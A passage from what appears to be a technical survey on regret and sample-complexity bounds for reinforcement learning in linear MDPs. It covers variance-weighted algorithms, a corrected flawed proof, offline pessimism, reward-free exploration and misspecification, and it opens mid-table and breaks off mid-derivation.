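|---|---|---|
| Confidence radius | $dH$ | $\sqrt d$ |
| Root of the summed noise scales | $\sqrt{HK}$ | $H\sqrt K$ |
| Potential lemma over H steps | $\sqrt{dH}$ | $\sqrt{dH}$ |
| Product | $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$ | $dH^{3/2}\sqrt K$ |

### Separating the optimal value from the gap

The Bernstein-type inequality gives a radius of $\sqrt{d}$ for one fixed value function. But the learner's estimated value function depends on the data, and covering the whole class of possible estimates in a Bernstein bound would raise the radius to order $d^{3/2}$.

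One option is to avoid the bonus, because the bonus matrix makes the class of value functions so large. ELEANOR, an algorithm by Zanette and co-authors that predates the variance-weighted ones, does this by solving a constrained optimisation problem that imposes optimism only at the initial state. Its regret is of order $dH^2\sqrt K$, which is optimal in $d$, but nobody knows how to solve the optimisation problem efficiently.

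The algorithms that keep the bonus split the estimate instead. Azar, Osband and Munos introduced the split for tabular MDPs in 2017. Write $\varepsilon_i(V)=V(s'_i)-(P_hV)(s_i,a_i)$ for the noise in observation i. It is linear in V, so

$$\sum_i\bar\sigma_i^{-2}\phi_i\,\varepsilon_i(V_{h+1}^k)=\sum_i\bar\sigma_i^{-2}\phi_i\,\varepsilon_i(V_{h+1}^\star)+\sum_i\bar\sigma_i^{-2}\phi_i\,\varepsilon_i(V_{h+1}^k-V_{h+1}^\star).$$

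As in the analysis of UCB-VI, the sum that contains $V^\star$ can be bounded without a covering argument. Its length is of order √d as long as $\bar\sigma_i^2$ is at least the variance of $V^\star$ at the next state.

The gap $V^k-V^\star$ does depend on the data and still needs a cover. In the algorithm of He and colleagues, the logarithm of the covering number is about $d^3H$. The gap shrinks as the learner improves, though, and so does its variance. Suppose the weights satisfy

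$$\text{variance of the gap at observation } i\;\le\;\frac{\bar\sigma_i^2}{d^3H}.$$

After rescaling, the noise from the gap has variance at most $1/(d^3H)$. The union bound multiplies this by $d^3H$, so the two factors cancel and the sum is again of order $\sqrt{d}$. The cover therefore no longer affects the radius, provided the learner can find weights large enough to satisfy this variance bound and small enough to keep the sum of the $\bar\sigma^2$ near $H^2K$.

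### How LSVI-UCB++ works

LSVI-UCB++ is the algorithm that He and colleagues designed around this condition. Its variance estimate uses the linear structure once more. The square of a value function is also a bounded function of the state, so its average $P_h(V^2)$ is linear in the features too. One weighted regression on $V(s')$ and another on $V(s')^2$ estimate the two moments, and the estimated variance is the second moment minus the square of the first. The algorithm then adds three safety terms:

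| Part of σ² | Largest value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated variance of $V_{h+1}^k$ | H² | The noise itself |
| E | 2H² | Errors in the two estimated moments |
| D | d³H³ | The change in variance from $V^k$ to $V^\star$, and d³H times the variance of their gap |
| Constant | H | A floor, so that no weight is too large |

The number in the regression is

$$\bar\sigma=\max\Big\{\sigma,\;\sqrt H,\;2d^3H^2\,\|\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^{1/2}\Big\}.$$

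The last entry gives less weight to observations in directions with little data, as the sharper Bernstein-type inequality requires. The printed algorithm has H where this formula has √H, but the proofs use √H. With H, every $\bar\sigma^2$ would be at least H², so the sum over all visits would be at least H³K and the √H improvement would disappear. A floor of √H adds only H²K to the sum, no more than the variances themselves do.

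To compute D, the algorithm needs to know how far $V^k$ is from the unknown $V^\star$. It therefore keeps a pessimistic estimate next to the optimistic one:

$$Q_h^k=\min\big\{r_h+\phi^\top\hat w_h^k+\beta\,\|\phi\|_{(\Sigma_h^k)^{-1}},\;Q_h^{k-1},\;H\big\},$$

$$\check Q_h^k=\max\big\{r_h+\phi^\top\check w_h^k-\bar\beta\,\|\phi\|_{(\Sigma_h^k)^{-1}},\;\check Q_h^{k-1},\;0\big\}.$$

The vector $\check w$ comes from a weighted regression on the pessimistic values. Since $V^\star$ lies between the two estimates, their difference is an observable upper bound on the gap. The variance of the gap is at most 2H times the gap's average over the next state, which gives D the form

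$$D=\min\big\{4d^3H^2\big(\phi^\top\hat w-\phi^\top\check w+2\bar\beta\,\|\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\big),\;d^3H^3\big\}.$$

The analysis starts from the radius $\bar\beta$, which is of order $d^{3/2}H$ and comes from the covering argument. The radius β is smaller, of order √d. The proofs for the two radii depend on each other and proceed by induction backwards from the last step. If the optimistic and pessimistic estimates are valid at step h + 1, the variance estimates are valid at step h. The Bernstein-type inequality then justifies the radius β at step h, so the optimistic and pessimistic estimates are valid at step h too.

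The algorithm sets a transition's weight in the episode in which the transition occurs, but reuses the transition in every later regression with a newer value function, so the weight must be large enough for all of those functions. The minimum with $Q_h^{k-1}$ in the optimistic update ensures this. It prevents the optimistic estimate from increasing, so the gap at any state never grows and a weight that is valid once stays valid.

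Taking minima enlarges the class of value functions. After k updates, $Q^k$ is the minimum of k functions, each with its own bonus matrix, so the logarithm of the covering number is about k·d². If the algorithm updated in every episode, this logarithm would grow like K and make the bound useless. LSVI-UCB++ therefore updates its value functions only when the determinant of the weighted Gram matrix at some step has doubled since the last update. Each determinant can double only about d log K times, so there are at most about dH log K updates, and the logarithm of the covering number is about d³H, up to logarithmic factors. For d = H = 10, λ = 1/H² and a million episodes, the determinant bound allows about 2,000 updates.

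Waiting for the determinant to double makes the width at most √2 times what the current matrix would give. The regression vectors change in every episode, but while the value function stays the same, the algorithm only has to add one new term to each sum. This lowers the computing time from order $d^2AHK^2$ for LSVI-UCB to $d^4AH^3K$ up to logarithms, which is less once K exceeds d²H², or 10,000 episodes in the example.

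### The flawed first proof and its two repairs

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu, Chen and Huang, 2022) was the first paper to announce the optimal rate for linear MDPs. Its algorithm, LSVI-UCB⁺, already had weighted regression, a Bernstein-type bonus and the split into $V^\star$ and the gap. To handle the problem of timing, LSVI-UCB⁺ computed an additional "over-optimistic" value function with a larger bonus, where LSVI-UCB++ takes minima. A lemma stated that the over-optimistic function of an episode $i$ is at least as large as the ordinary optimistic function of every later episode $j$. If the lemma holds, the gap computed from the over-optimistic function in episode $i$ gives a weight that stays valid.

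The lemma is proved by induction over the steps, but the inductive step is wrong. The over-optimistic estimate at step h averages the *ordinary* estimate at step h + 1, so the inductive step is valid only if the ordinary estimate of episode i is at least that of episode j. The induction hypothesis gives this bound only for the over-optimistic estimate of episode i. Suppose that at some state of step h + 1 the ordinary estimate is 8 in episode i and 8.5 in episode j, because new data raised the regression by more than the bonus fell. If the over-optimistic estimate in episode i is 9, the hypothesis holds, since 9 exceeds 8.5. But the inductive step requires 8 to be at least 8.5, which is false. Without the lemma, a weight may be too large for some later value function, and the Bernstein-type inequality no longer applies.

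He and colleagues and Agarwal, Jin and Zhang found the error independently, and each group published an algorithm that reaches the optimal rate. According to Agarwal, Jin and Zhang, changing the analysis alone could not have fixed the original algorithm. He and colleagues dropped the over-optimistic function, made the ordinary estimate monotone, and used rare updates to limit the size of the cover.

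VOQL (Variance-weighted Optimistic Q-Learning) keeps the over-optimistic function but computes it differently. The over-optimistic estimate at step h averages the one at step h + 1, as the induction requires. It comes from an unweighted regression, and its bonus includes twice the ordinary bonus as a margin. VOQL uses an over-pessimistic function in place of $\check Q$. Because VOQL takes no minimum over episodes, the logarithm of its cover's size stays at order d².

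VOQL needs a more complicated policy to achieve this. The weights depend on the difference between the over-optimistic and over-pessimistic functions, and this difference shrinks reliably only if the agent sometimes acts on the over-optimistic function. The agent follows the ordinary optimistic function until it reaches a state where the two optimistic functions differ by more than a threshold, then follows the over-optimistic one for the rest of the episode. The policy is not Markov, because the action at a state can depend on the states before it.

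Hu and colleagues added an erratum to the first page of their paper, in which they acknowledge the error, credit both groups with the first valid proofs, and refer readers to those groups' papers. The corrected version of LSVI-UCB⁺ uses the rare updates of He and colleagues.

### The lower-order term

With probability at least 1 − 7δ, the regret of LSVI-UCB++ is of order

$$d\sqrt{H^3K}+d^7H^8,$$

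up to logarithms. The second term does not grow with K, apart from logarithms, so it disappears from statements about large K. For d = H = 10 it is 10¹⁵. The leading term exceeds it only when

$$K\ge d^{12}H^{13}=10^{25}.$$

At a billion episodes per second, this would take about 300 million years.

VOQL has a smaller constant term. Agarwal, Jin and Zhang scale rewards so that the total per episode is at most 1, which gives regret of order $d\sqrt{HK}+d^6H^5$. With rewards of up to 1 per step, both terms grow by a factor of H, to $d\sqrt{H^3K}+d^6H^6$. The table compares the three bounds for d = H = 10, ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

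| Algorithm | Bound | Episodes until it falls below KH | Episodes until it beats LSVI-UCB's bound | Episodes until the leading term dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ | 10⁵ | – | – |
| VOQL | $d\sqrt{H^3K}+d^6H^6$ | 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁹ |
| LSVI-UCB++ | $d\sqrt{H^3K}+d^7H^8$ | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 10²⁵ |

The older algorithm, though asymptotically worse, has the better guarantee for any run that a computer could carry out. This is little evidence that it works better, since LSVI-UCB++ had the lower regret in the 2026 simulations with hand-set bonuses.

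The constant is so large because of the term D in the variance estimate, which multiplies the gap by 4d³H² to offset the size of the cover. In the example, this factor is 400,000. For D to fall below the floor of H = 10, the estimated gap must be less than 0.000025, on values that run up to 10. Until then, the weights reflect the learner's uncertainty far more than the actual variance. With $\bar\beta=d^{3/2}H\approx316$, the part of D that involves only $\bar\beta$ falls below the floor only if the weighted Gram matrix has a precision of about $6\times10^{14}$ in the direction of φ. One transition adds at most 1/H to that precision, so the learner needs at least $6\times10^{15}$ episodes.

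The intermediate bounds of He and colleagues produce three constant terms, of orders $d^{7.5}H^5$, $d^4H^8$ and $d^{6.25}H^{8.5}$. The theorem summarises them as $d^7H^8$, which is accurate if $d$ is at most $H^6$ and $H$ is at most $d^{1.5}$. In the example, the third term is about $6 \times 10^{14}$, nearly all of the total. It comes from the sum of the estimated variances, where $D$ enters. Some of the excess is probably avoidable. Agarwal, Jin and Zhang say they did not try to optimise the powers of $H$ in their own constant term and that a more careful analysis may easily improve them.

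### General function classes

The same ideas work for value functions that are not linear in known features. Suppose the learner fits its estimates from a class $\mathcal F$ of functions of (s,a). In place of the elliptical width, Agarwal, Jin and Zhang measure how much two functions in the class can differ at a pair z although they nearly agree on the past data:

$$D_{\mathcal F}^2(z)=\sup_{g}\;\frac{g(z)^2}{\lambda+\sum_i g(z_i)^2/\bar\sigma_i^2}.$$

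Here g runs over all differences between two functions in the class. For linear functions this is the squared elliptical width up to scaling. The generalised eluder dimension of the class is the largest possible sum, over a run, of these squared widths divided by $\bar\sigma^2$, with each term capped at 1. It takes the place of the potential lemma, and for linear classes it is of order d up to logarithms. With rewards of up to 1 per step, VOQL's leading term is then of order

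$$\sqrt{\dim(\mathcal F)\,\log|\mathcal F|\;H^3K}.$$

A linear class has a dimension of order d and, after discretisation, a log-size of order d, so the bound is again $d\sqrt{H^3K}$. The size of the bonus class affects only the constant term. In an earlier bound for general classes by Wang and co-authors, a covering number of the state-action space multiplied the leading term.

This generality requires the strong assumption that, for every bounded function V, the class at least approximately contains the averages of V and V² over the next state. Linear MDPs satisfy this assumption automatically.

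In *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and Gu (2023) reach the same leading rate with a Markov policy. Their algorithm, MQL-UCB, extends the monotone values and rare updates of LSVI-UCB++ to general function classes. It updates when the accumulated widths of the new data pass a threshold, because a nonlinear class has no Gram matrix whose determinant could double. MQL-UCB changes its policy about dim·H times, up to logarithms, whereas VOQL needs about dim²·H changes. For linear MDPs, Gao and co-authors had earlier shown that every deterministic algorithm needs at least order dH/log d changes.

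The number of policy changes matters in its own right when deploying a policy is slow. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system, which may take weeks to release a new policy but collects large amounts of data every minute.

The regret bound also adapts to the variance of the problem. Its leading term contains only the variances, which are zero when transitions are deterministic, so the regret in such an MDP is nearly constant.

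### Adversarial rewards and constraints

When an adversary may change the rewards between episodes, the learner competes with the best fixed policy in hindsight. The difficulty in this setting was to reach √K regret at all with a polynomial-time algorithm. For learners that see only the rewards they receive, the regret bound fell from order $K^{14/15}$ in 2021 to $K^{8/9}$ and $K^{6/7}$ in 2023 and $K^{3/4}$ in 2024. Another 2024 method reached √K but had to enumerate exponentially many policies.

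*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* closed this gap in October 2026, with regret of order $d^5H^{9/2}\sqrt K$. It treats the whole problem as one linear bandit. Each policy corresponds to a vector of $dH$ numbers, its expected features at every step, and the expected reward of an episode is linear in this vector. The learner does not know which vectors are possible, because that depends on the transitions. The algorithm starts from a convex set that contains all of them and plays points from it. For each point, it either finds a mixture of policies that nearly produces the point or, if confidence bounds from past transitions certify that no policy can produce it, cuts the point off with a plane. A bonus in the updates corrects for the bias from playing mixtures that match their points only approximately. The only reward feedback the learner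 needs is the total for each episode.

The lower bound for fixed rewards also applies here. The new bound has the optimal dependence on K, but it exceeds the lower bound by a factor of d⁴H³, which is 10⁷ in the example. The new bound falls below the trivial bound KH only after about $d^{10}H^7=10^{17}$ episodes.

Covering numbers were also the obstacle in a related problem, where the agent must keep an expected cost below a limit while maximizing reward. The costs and rewards may change adversarially, and the agent sees both functions in full after each episode. The best earlier algorithm for linear MDPs had regret and constraint violation of order $K^{3/4}$. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, trace this rate to policy mixing, which perturbs the policy slightly in every episode to keep the algorithm stable. Each perturbation makes the policy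 more complex, which enlarges the class of value functions that must be covered.

Their algorithm reaches √K for both quantities by stabilising the updates with an adaptive regulariser, so it needs no mixing. The variable that sets the penalty for violating the constraint could also make the cover too large. The logarithm of the covering number contains d² times the logarithm of the largest possible penalty, and the simplest bound on the penalty is exponential in K. With that bound, the term would grow as d²K, the same growth that rare updates prevent in LSVI-UCB++. Yu and colleagues cap the penalty at a polynomial in K, which reduces the term to d² log K, and prove that the cap does not change how the penalty evolves.

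## Model error with a simulator or a fixed dataset

When a learner explores, its data and its actions depend on each other, so the confidence radius and the elliptical widths are hard to study separately. Without exploration, they can be studied separately. With a simulator, the learner can make every width small by choosing where to sample. With a fixed dataset, it cannot add samples, and a width can stay large however many samples the dataset contains.

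### Choosing the queries with a simulator

Suppose the learner can query a simulator, or generative model, n times for one step and wants to minimize the largest width.

Let $\Lambda=\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top$, without regularisation. The squared widths of the queried pairs add up to the trace of $\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda$, which is d. Their average is d/n, so no choice of queries can bring the largest squared width below d/n. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem shows that the learner can reach this limit, apart from rounding. In the form that Jamieson uses, there is a distribution ρ on at most d(d+1)/2 state-action pairs with

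$$\max_{s,a}\;\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda(\rho)^{-1}\phi(s,a)\le d,\qquad\Lambda(\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^\top\big].$$

Statisticians call ρ a G-optimal design. To prove the inequality, let ρ maximise $\log\det\Lambda(\rho)$. Moving a small share of its probability to a single pair with features φ changes the log-determinant at the rate $\phi^\top\Lambda(\rho)^{-1}\phi-d$. At the maximum, no such move can increase the log-determinant, so $\phi^\top\Lambda(\rho)^{-1}\phi\le d$ for every pair.

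The learner then queries each chosen pair in proportion to ρ, rounding up, which adds at most d² queries. Every pair, queried or not, now has an effective sample count of at least n/d.

Suppose the van example has one pair where the roads are certainly clear and another where they are certainly blocked. The optimal design splits the queries evenly between them. With 925 queries, the effective count is about 462 at each extreme and 925 at the midpoint. The earlier dataset also had 925 transitions, but its effective count at (0, 1) was only 15.

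### Fresh samples instead of a cover

For an exploring learner, $\hat V_{h+1}$ depends on the noise at step h. With a simulator, the learner queries step h + 1 at the pairs in the design, whatever next states its queries at step h return, so $\hat V_{h+1}$ is independent of the samples at step h. The bound for a fixed value function therefore applies, and β is of order $H\sqrt d$ without a cover of value functions. The learner also needs no bonus. If the transitions differ from step to step, this independence requires no extra samples, since each $P_h$ needs its own samples anyway.

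The model error is then at most of order $H\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt{d/n}=Hd/\sqrt n$ at every pair. The greedy policy loses at most 2H times the largest error, where half of this bound accounts for overestimating the greedy policy's value and half for underestimating the optimal policy's value. For a loss of ε, the learner therefore needs about $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ queries per step, or $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ in total.

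Because the design depends only on the features, the noise bound is also simpler. Jamieson covers the directions of the d-dimensional space with $6^d$ points and bounds the length of the noise sum by

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\big(d\log6+\log(2/\delta)\big)},$$

which does not grow with n. For d = H = 10 and δ = 0.01 shared among the ten steps, this is 14.3σ. With σ = H/2, β is about 71, and a loss of at most 1 takes about 20 million queries per step, or 200 million in total. LSVI-UCB, with its published constants, needed 7 × 10¹¹ episodes of ten steps each. The two orders of magnitude, $d^2H^5$ and $d^3H^5$, differ only by a factor of 10, so most of the gap comes from constants and logarithms.

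### Anchor pairs and the optimal sample size

The sharpest results for simulators concern discounted MDPs, which never end and in which a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ, for some γ below 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. Yang and Wang proved that every algorithm needs at least about

$$\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

queries in the worst case, up to logarithms. This is linear in d, whereas the argument from optimal design gives d².

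A condition on the features removes the extra factor. Suppose there are d "anchor" pairs with linearly independent features, and every feature vector is a weighted average of theirs, with weights $\lambda_i(s,a)$ that are nonnegative and sum to 1. Then

$$(PV)(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i(s,a)\,(PV)(s_i,a_i).$$

The learner estimates only d averages, one at each anchor. The error at any other pair is a weighted average of these d errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. With n/d queries at each anchor, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of order $H\sqrt{d/n}$ up to logarithms. This is smaller than the bound from optimal design by a factor of √d, because the union bound covers only d points instead of every direction. In the example with d = H = 10, the learner needs about 2 million queries per step instead of 20 million.

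Under the anchor condition, Yang and Wang reach the lower bound with a form of Q-learning that uses variance reduction and confidence bounds. Wang, Yan and Fan (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model*, reach it with a simpler, model-based method. They estimate the next-state distribution at each anchor by counting, extend it to all other state-action pairs with the weights $\lambda_i$, and plan in the resulting model with any planner. The extended model is an MDP because the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The guarantee holds for ε up to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/2}$, and the rewards can be any known function of the state and action. They also prove a bound of order $d/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ for plain Q-learning and show that its dependence on γ is sharp. With γ = 0.99, plain Q-learning needs about 100 times as many samples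 as the model-based method.

Not every feature set has anchors. With d = 3, the features of a linear MDP lie in a plane, and if they fill a disc, every point on its edge would have to be an anchor. Yang and Wang's basic algorithm has a weaker requirement: d representative pairs whose features can be combined to give any feature vector, using weights whose absolute values sum to at most a constant L. In a linear MDP the weights always sum to 1, so L = 1 is the anchor condition. The basic algorithm's bound is of order $d/((1-\gamma)^7\varepsilon^2)$, which for γ = 0.99 is 10⁸ times the optimal bound.

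### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the learner is given K trajectories and cannot collect more. It may prefer actions that look good only because the data contain so little about them. For example, a problem might have one state, one step and 100 actions, whose rewards have normal noise with standard deviation 1. One action has mean reward 0.5 and appears in the data a million times. The other 99 have mean reward 0 and appear once each. The largest of those 99 single rewards is typically about 2.5, so the action with the highest sample mean is almost certainly one whose true mean is 0.

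Subtracting a margin for uncertainty fixes this. With probability 99%, a margin of 4.5/√N, where N is the number of tries, covers the errors of all 100 actions, so the good action scores at least 0.49 and the others at most 0.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, turn this into an algorithm for linear MDPs called pessimistic value iteration. It runs the same ridge regression as LSVI-UCB but subtracts the bonus:

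$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\hat w_h-\beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}},\quad\text{clipped to } [0,\,H-h+1].$$

The learner plays the greedy policy $\hat\pi$ for these estimates. The data need only come from the MDP in question, and the collector may have chosen actions by any rule, even one that depended on earlier outcomes. The sign of the bonus does not affect the distance between two value functions, so the covering argument is unchanged and β is again of order dH.

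The guarantee follows in two steps. On the good event, $\hat Q_h$ lies below the true backup $r_h+P_h\hat V_{h+1}$ by at least 0 and at most $2\beta\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$. By induction from the last step, $\hat V_h$ therefore never exceeds the true value of $\hat\pi$, so the loss of $\hat\pi$ is at most $V_1^\star-\hat V_1$. Now let $a^\star=\pi_h^\star(s)$ be the optimal action. Since $\hat V_h(s)$ is a maximum over actions, it is at least $\hat Q_h(s,a^\star)$, and so

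$$V_h^\star(s)-\hat V_h(s)\le\big(P_h(V_{h+1}^\star-\hat V_{h+1})\big)(s,a^\star)+2\beta\,\|\phi(s,a^\star)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}.$$

Applying this at every step along the optimal policy's path gives

$$V_1^\star(s_1)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\le2\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\Big[\|\phi(s_h,a_h)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\Big].$$

This bound uses the widths along the optimal policy's path, whereas the regret bound for LSVI-UCB uses those along the learner's own path, where each visit adds data. Here, only the dataset can make the widths small. The total number of samples appears only in the logarithm in β, and the widths off the optimal policy's path do not appear at all.

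### A million samples and one missing direction

Suppose an agent chooses once among four actions and then lands in a state whose value, given by a known function V, lies between 0 and 10. The transitions mix three unknown distributions, so d = 3. The dataset has a million transitions, half from action A and half from action B. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the radius for this fixed V is about 52.

| Action | Features | Observations | Effective count | Margin subtracted | True average of V |
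|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 500,000 | 500,001 | 0.07 | 6 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 500,000 | 500,001 | 0.07 | 4 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 1,000,002 | 0.05 | 5 |
| D | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 52 | 9 |

The data determine C's value more precisely than any other action's, although nobody tried C. They contain no information about D. The pessimistic learner gives D a score of 0, picks A and loses 3. The guarantee for D is 2 × 52 = 104, which is too large to be useful.

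If the average at D were 2 instead of 9, A would be the best action, and the same dataset would guarantee a loss of at most 0.15 despite the gap in the data. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart from the data, so none can do well in both. Picking A loses 3 if the average is 9, and picking D loses 4 if it is 2. Even a learner that randomises has an expected loss of at least 12/7, about 1.7, in one of the cases.

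By contrast, a dataset of only 2,000 transitions, all from D, would guarantee a loss of at most about 2 when D is best. A sample improves the guarantee only to the extent that its features point in a direction the optimal policy uses.

### What coverage is enough

Jin, Yang and Wang show that the widths in their bound are unavoidable. For any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a dataset on which the expected ratio of the loss to the sum of widths along the optimal path is at least a constant. In the hard case, the agent chooses at the first step between actions whose success probabilities are nearly unknown, and its later actions have no effect. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of β, which is of order dH.

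The usual √K rate returns if the data cover the optimal policy. Suppose that, for a constant c, $\Lambda_h$ is at least $I+cK\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[\phi\phi^\top]$ at every step, and the optimal policy's features span r dimensions. The expected width is then at most $\sqrt{r/(cK)}$, and the loss is of order

$$dH^2\sqrt{r/K}\;\le\;d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K.$$

LSVI-UCB's average loss over K episodes is of the same order as the right-hand side. If the optimal policy always follows the same path, r = 1 and the factor of √d disappears.

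Least squares without the penalty needs the data to cover much more. Jamieson gives a bound of order $\sqrt{dH^4C/n}$, where C is the largest average squared width that any policy can encounter, with widths computed from the average of φφᵀ over the data. For data from an optimal design, C is at most d, and the bound matches the simulator's rate. In the example with four actions, C is infinite even when D is worthless.

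Data splitting can lower the radius β. Jin, Yang and Wang divide the trajectories into H equal groups and use the earliest group for the last step, the next group for the step before it, and so on. $\hat V_{h+1}$ then comes from earlier trajectories than the regression at step h, so no cover is needed and β falls to order $H\sqrt d$. Each regression uses only 1/H of the data, which makes the widths larger by a factor of √H. Splitting therefore tightens the bound when H is smaller than d.

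This kind of pessimism requires an error bound at every state-action pair. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) says it is unclear whether this is feasible for general function classes, and gives linear regression as the standard case where it works. Linear MDPs meet all the conditions for this case.

### Adding old data to new exploration

A learner that has both a dataset and the chance to explore can put the old transitions into the Gram matrix before its first episode. LSVI-UCB recomputes every regression target anyway, so transitions from the same MDP enter exactly as if they came from earlier episodes. The elliptical potential lemma then starts from the larger matrix $\Lambda_{\text{off}}$, and the sum of squared widths at one step is at most

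$$2\log\frac{\det\Lambda_h^{K+1}}{\det\Lambda_{\text{off}}}.$$

For d = 10, λ = 1 and 10,000 new episodes, this bound is 138 without old data. With 10,000 old transitions spread evenly over eight of ten orthogonal directions, it is at most 38, and 30 of that comes from the two directions with no old data.

This calculation assumes that the old data come from the same environment. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, study the one-step problem when the old data come from a different one. They prove that a learner given only a single bound on the total mismatch can have regret of order $\min\{\rho T,\sqrt{dT}\}$, even if it knows the old environment's parameters exactly, where ρ is the size of the mismatch and T the number of rounds. This is because the mismatch may or may not lie in a direction that affects the choice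 between actions. Their algorithm therefore uses a separate limit on the mismatch in each direction. It takes the smaller of two upper bounds, one computed from the new data alone and the other from the pooled data, so misleading old data cannot make the guarantee worse than that of a learner without them. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, prove a similar result over many steps for mixture models, with nearly matching lower bounds.

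For linear MDPs, old data can even improve the dependence on ε. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) describes a 2023 result by Wagenmaker and Pacchiano in which the leading term of the number of new samples falls from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon^{8/5}$. The improvement requires good coverage and a limited number of new samples. For ε = 0.01, the term falls from 10,000 to about 1,600, ignoring factors of d and H.

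### Exploring before the reward is known

In reward-free exploration, the agent first explores without seeing any rewards. It is then given a reward function and has to produce a good policy for it from the data it collected. This is useful when there are many goals in the same environment.

Since the optimal policy is unknown until the end, the widths have to be small along the path of every policy. The model-error bound also has to hold for the value functions of every reward. The second requirement is easy to meet in a linear MDP because a linear reward only adds $\theta_h$ to the coefficient vector w, so the value functions stay in the class that the cover already handles.

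Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, meet the first requirement by running LSVI-UCB with its own bonus, capped at H and divided by H, as the reward. The agent thus seeks out whatever it knows least about. By the recursion and the potential lemma, the value estimates $V_1^k$ at the start of the K episodes add up to at most order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$. Each estimate is at least the largest expected total of bonus/H that any policy could collect in that episode. Bonuses only shrink as data arrive, so the final bonus is no larger than any earlier one. For every policy, then, the expected total of the final bonuses is at most

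$$H\cdot\frac{\sqrt{d^3H^4K}}{K}=\sqrt{\frac{d^3H^6}{K}}$$

up to constants and logarithms. This total also bounds the loss of the policy that the agent computes once it learns the reward, so $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. LSVI-UCB needs $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a single known reward. Not knowing the reward thus costs a factor of H² in this analysis and nothing in d.

*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lowered the bound to a leading term of $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Its algorithm collects the data for each step in separate episodes, so the bonus matrix at step h + 1 can be treated as fixed when analyzing the data from step h. The cover then only has to handle the d entries of w, which keeps β at order $H\sqrt d$.

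The algorithm also uses fewer samples on features that are hard to reach. It sorts the feature vectors at each step into about $\log(\beta H/\varepsilon)$ sets, so that no policy reaches set $i$ with probability above $2^{1-i}$. In set $i$ it allows a width proportional to $2^i\varepsilon/(\beta H)$. The factors of $2^i$ in the probability and the width cancel, so every set adds the same amount to the loss. Getting the width that low in set $i$ takes about $d\beta^2H^2/(4^i\varepsilon^2)$ visits, and each visit takes about $2^i$ episodes. The sets that are easiest to reach therefore need the most episodes, about $d\beta^2H^2/\varepsilon^2=d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ per step.

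They also prove that every algorithm needs at least order $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case, even if it knows the reward from the start. So the worst-case dependence on $d$ is the same with and without the reward. In tabular MDPs, by contrast, the optimal sample size, ignoring $H$, is of order $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ without the reward and $SA/\varepsilon^2$ with it, because a learner that knows the reward can neglect transitions that lead to little reward.

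The full upper bound has a second term of order $d^{9/2}H^6/\varepsilon$. For d = H = 10, where values can be as large as 10, the leading term exceeds the second only when ε is below about 0.0003.

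## What happens when the linear assumption fails

The transition probabilities of a real environment are unlikely to be exactly linear in features chosen in advance. When they are not, the learner makes an error that more data does not remove. How much this harms learning depends on whether the transitions are still linear up to a small gap, the Bellman backups of linear functions are still linear, or only the optimal values are.

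### Transitions that are nearly linear

Jin and colleagues use a number ζ to bound how far the true process is from a linear model. At every state-action pair, $\phi^\top\mu_h$ must lie within total variation distance ζ of the true next-state distribution, and $\phi^\top\theta_h$ must lie within ζ of the true reward. With ζ = 0.01, the linear model may misplace up to 1% of the next-state probability.

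Take any V with values in [0, H] and let $w_V=\int V\,d\mu_h$. The average of V over the next state is now

$$(PV)(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top w_V+e(s,a),\qquad|e(s,a)|\le\zeta H.$$

Substituting this into the ridge decomposition adds two terms to the model error, with the same weights $\alpha_i(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_i$ as before:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i(s,a)\,e(s_i,a_i)\;-\;e(s,a).$$

The last term is at most ζH. The sum is harder to control, because $e(s_i,a_i)$ is a fixed property of the pair and does not have mean zero. In the worst case every $e(s_i,a_i)$ has the same sign as its weight, so the only available bound is ζH times the sum of the absolute weights. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz twice gives

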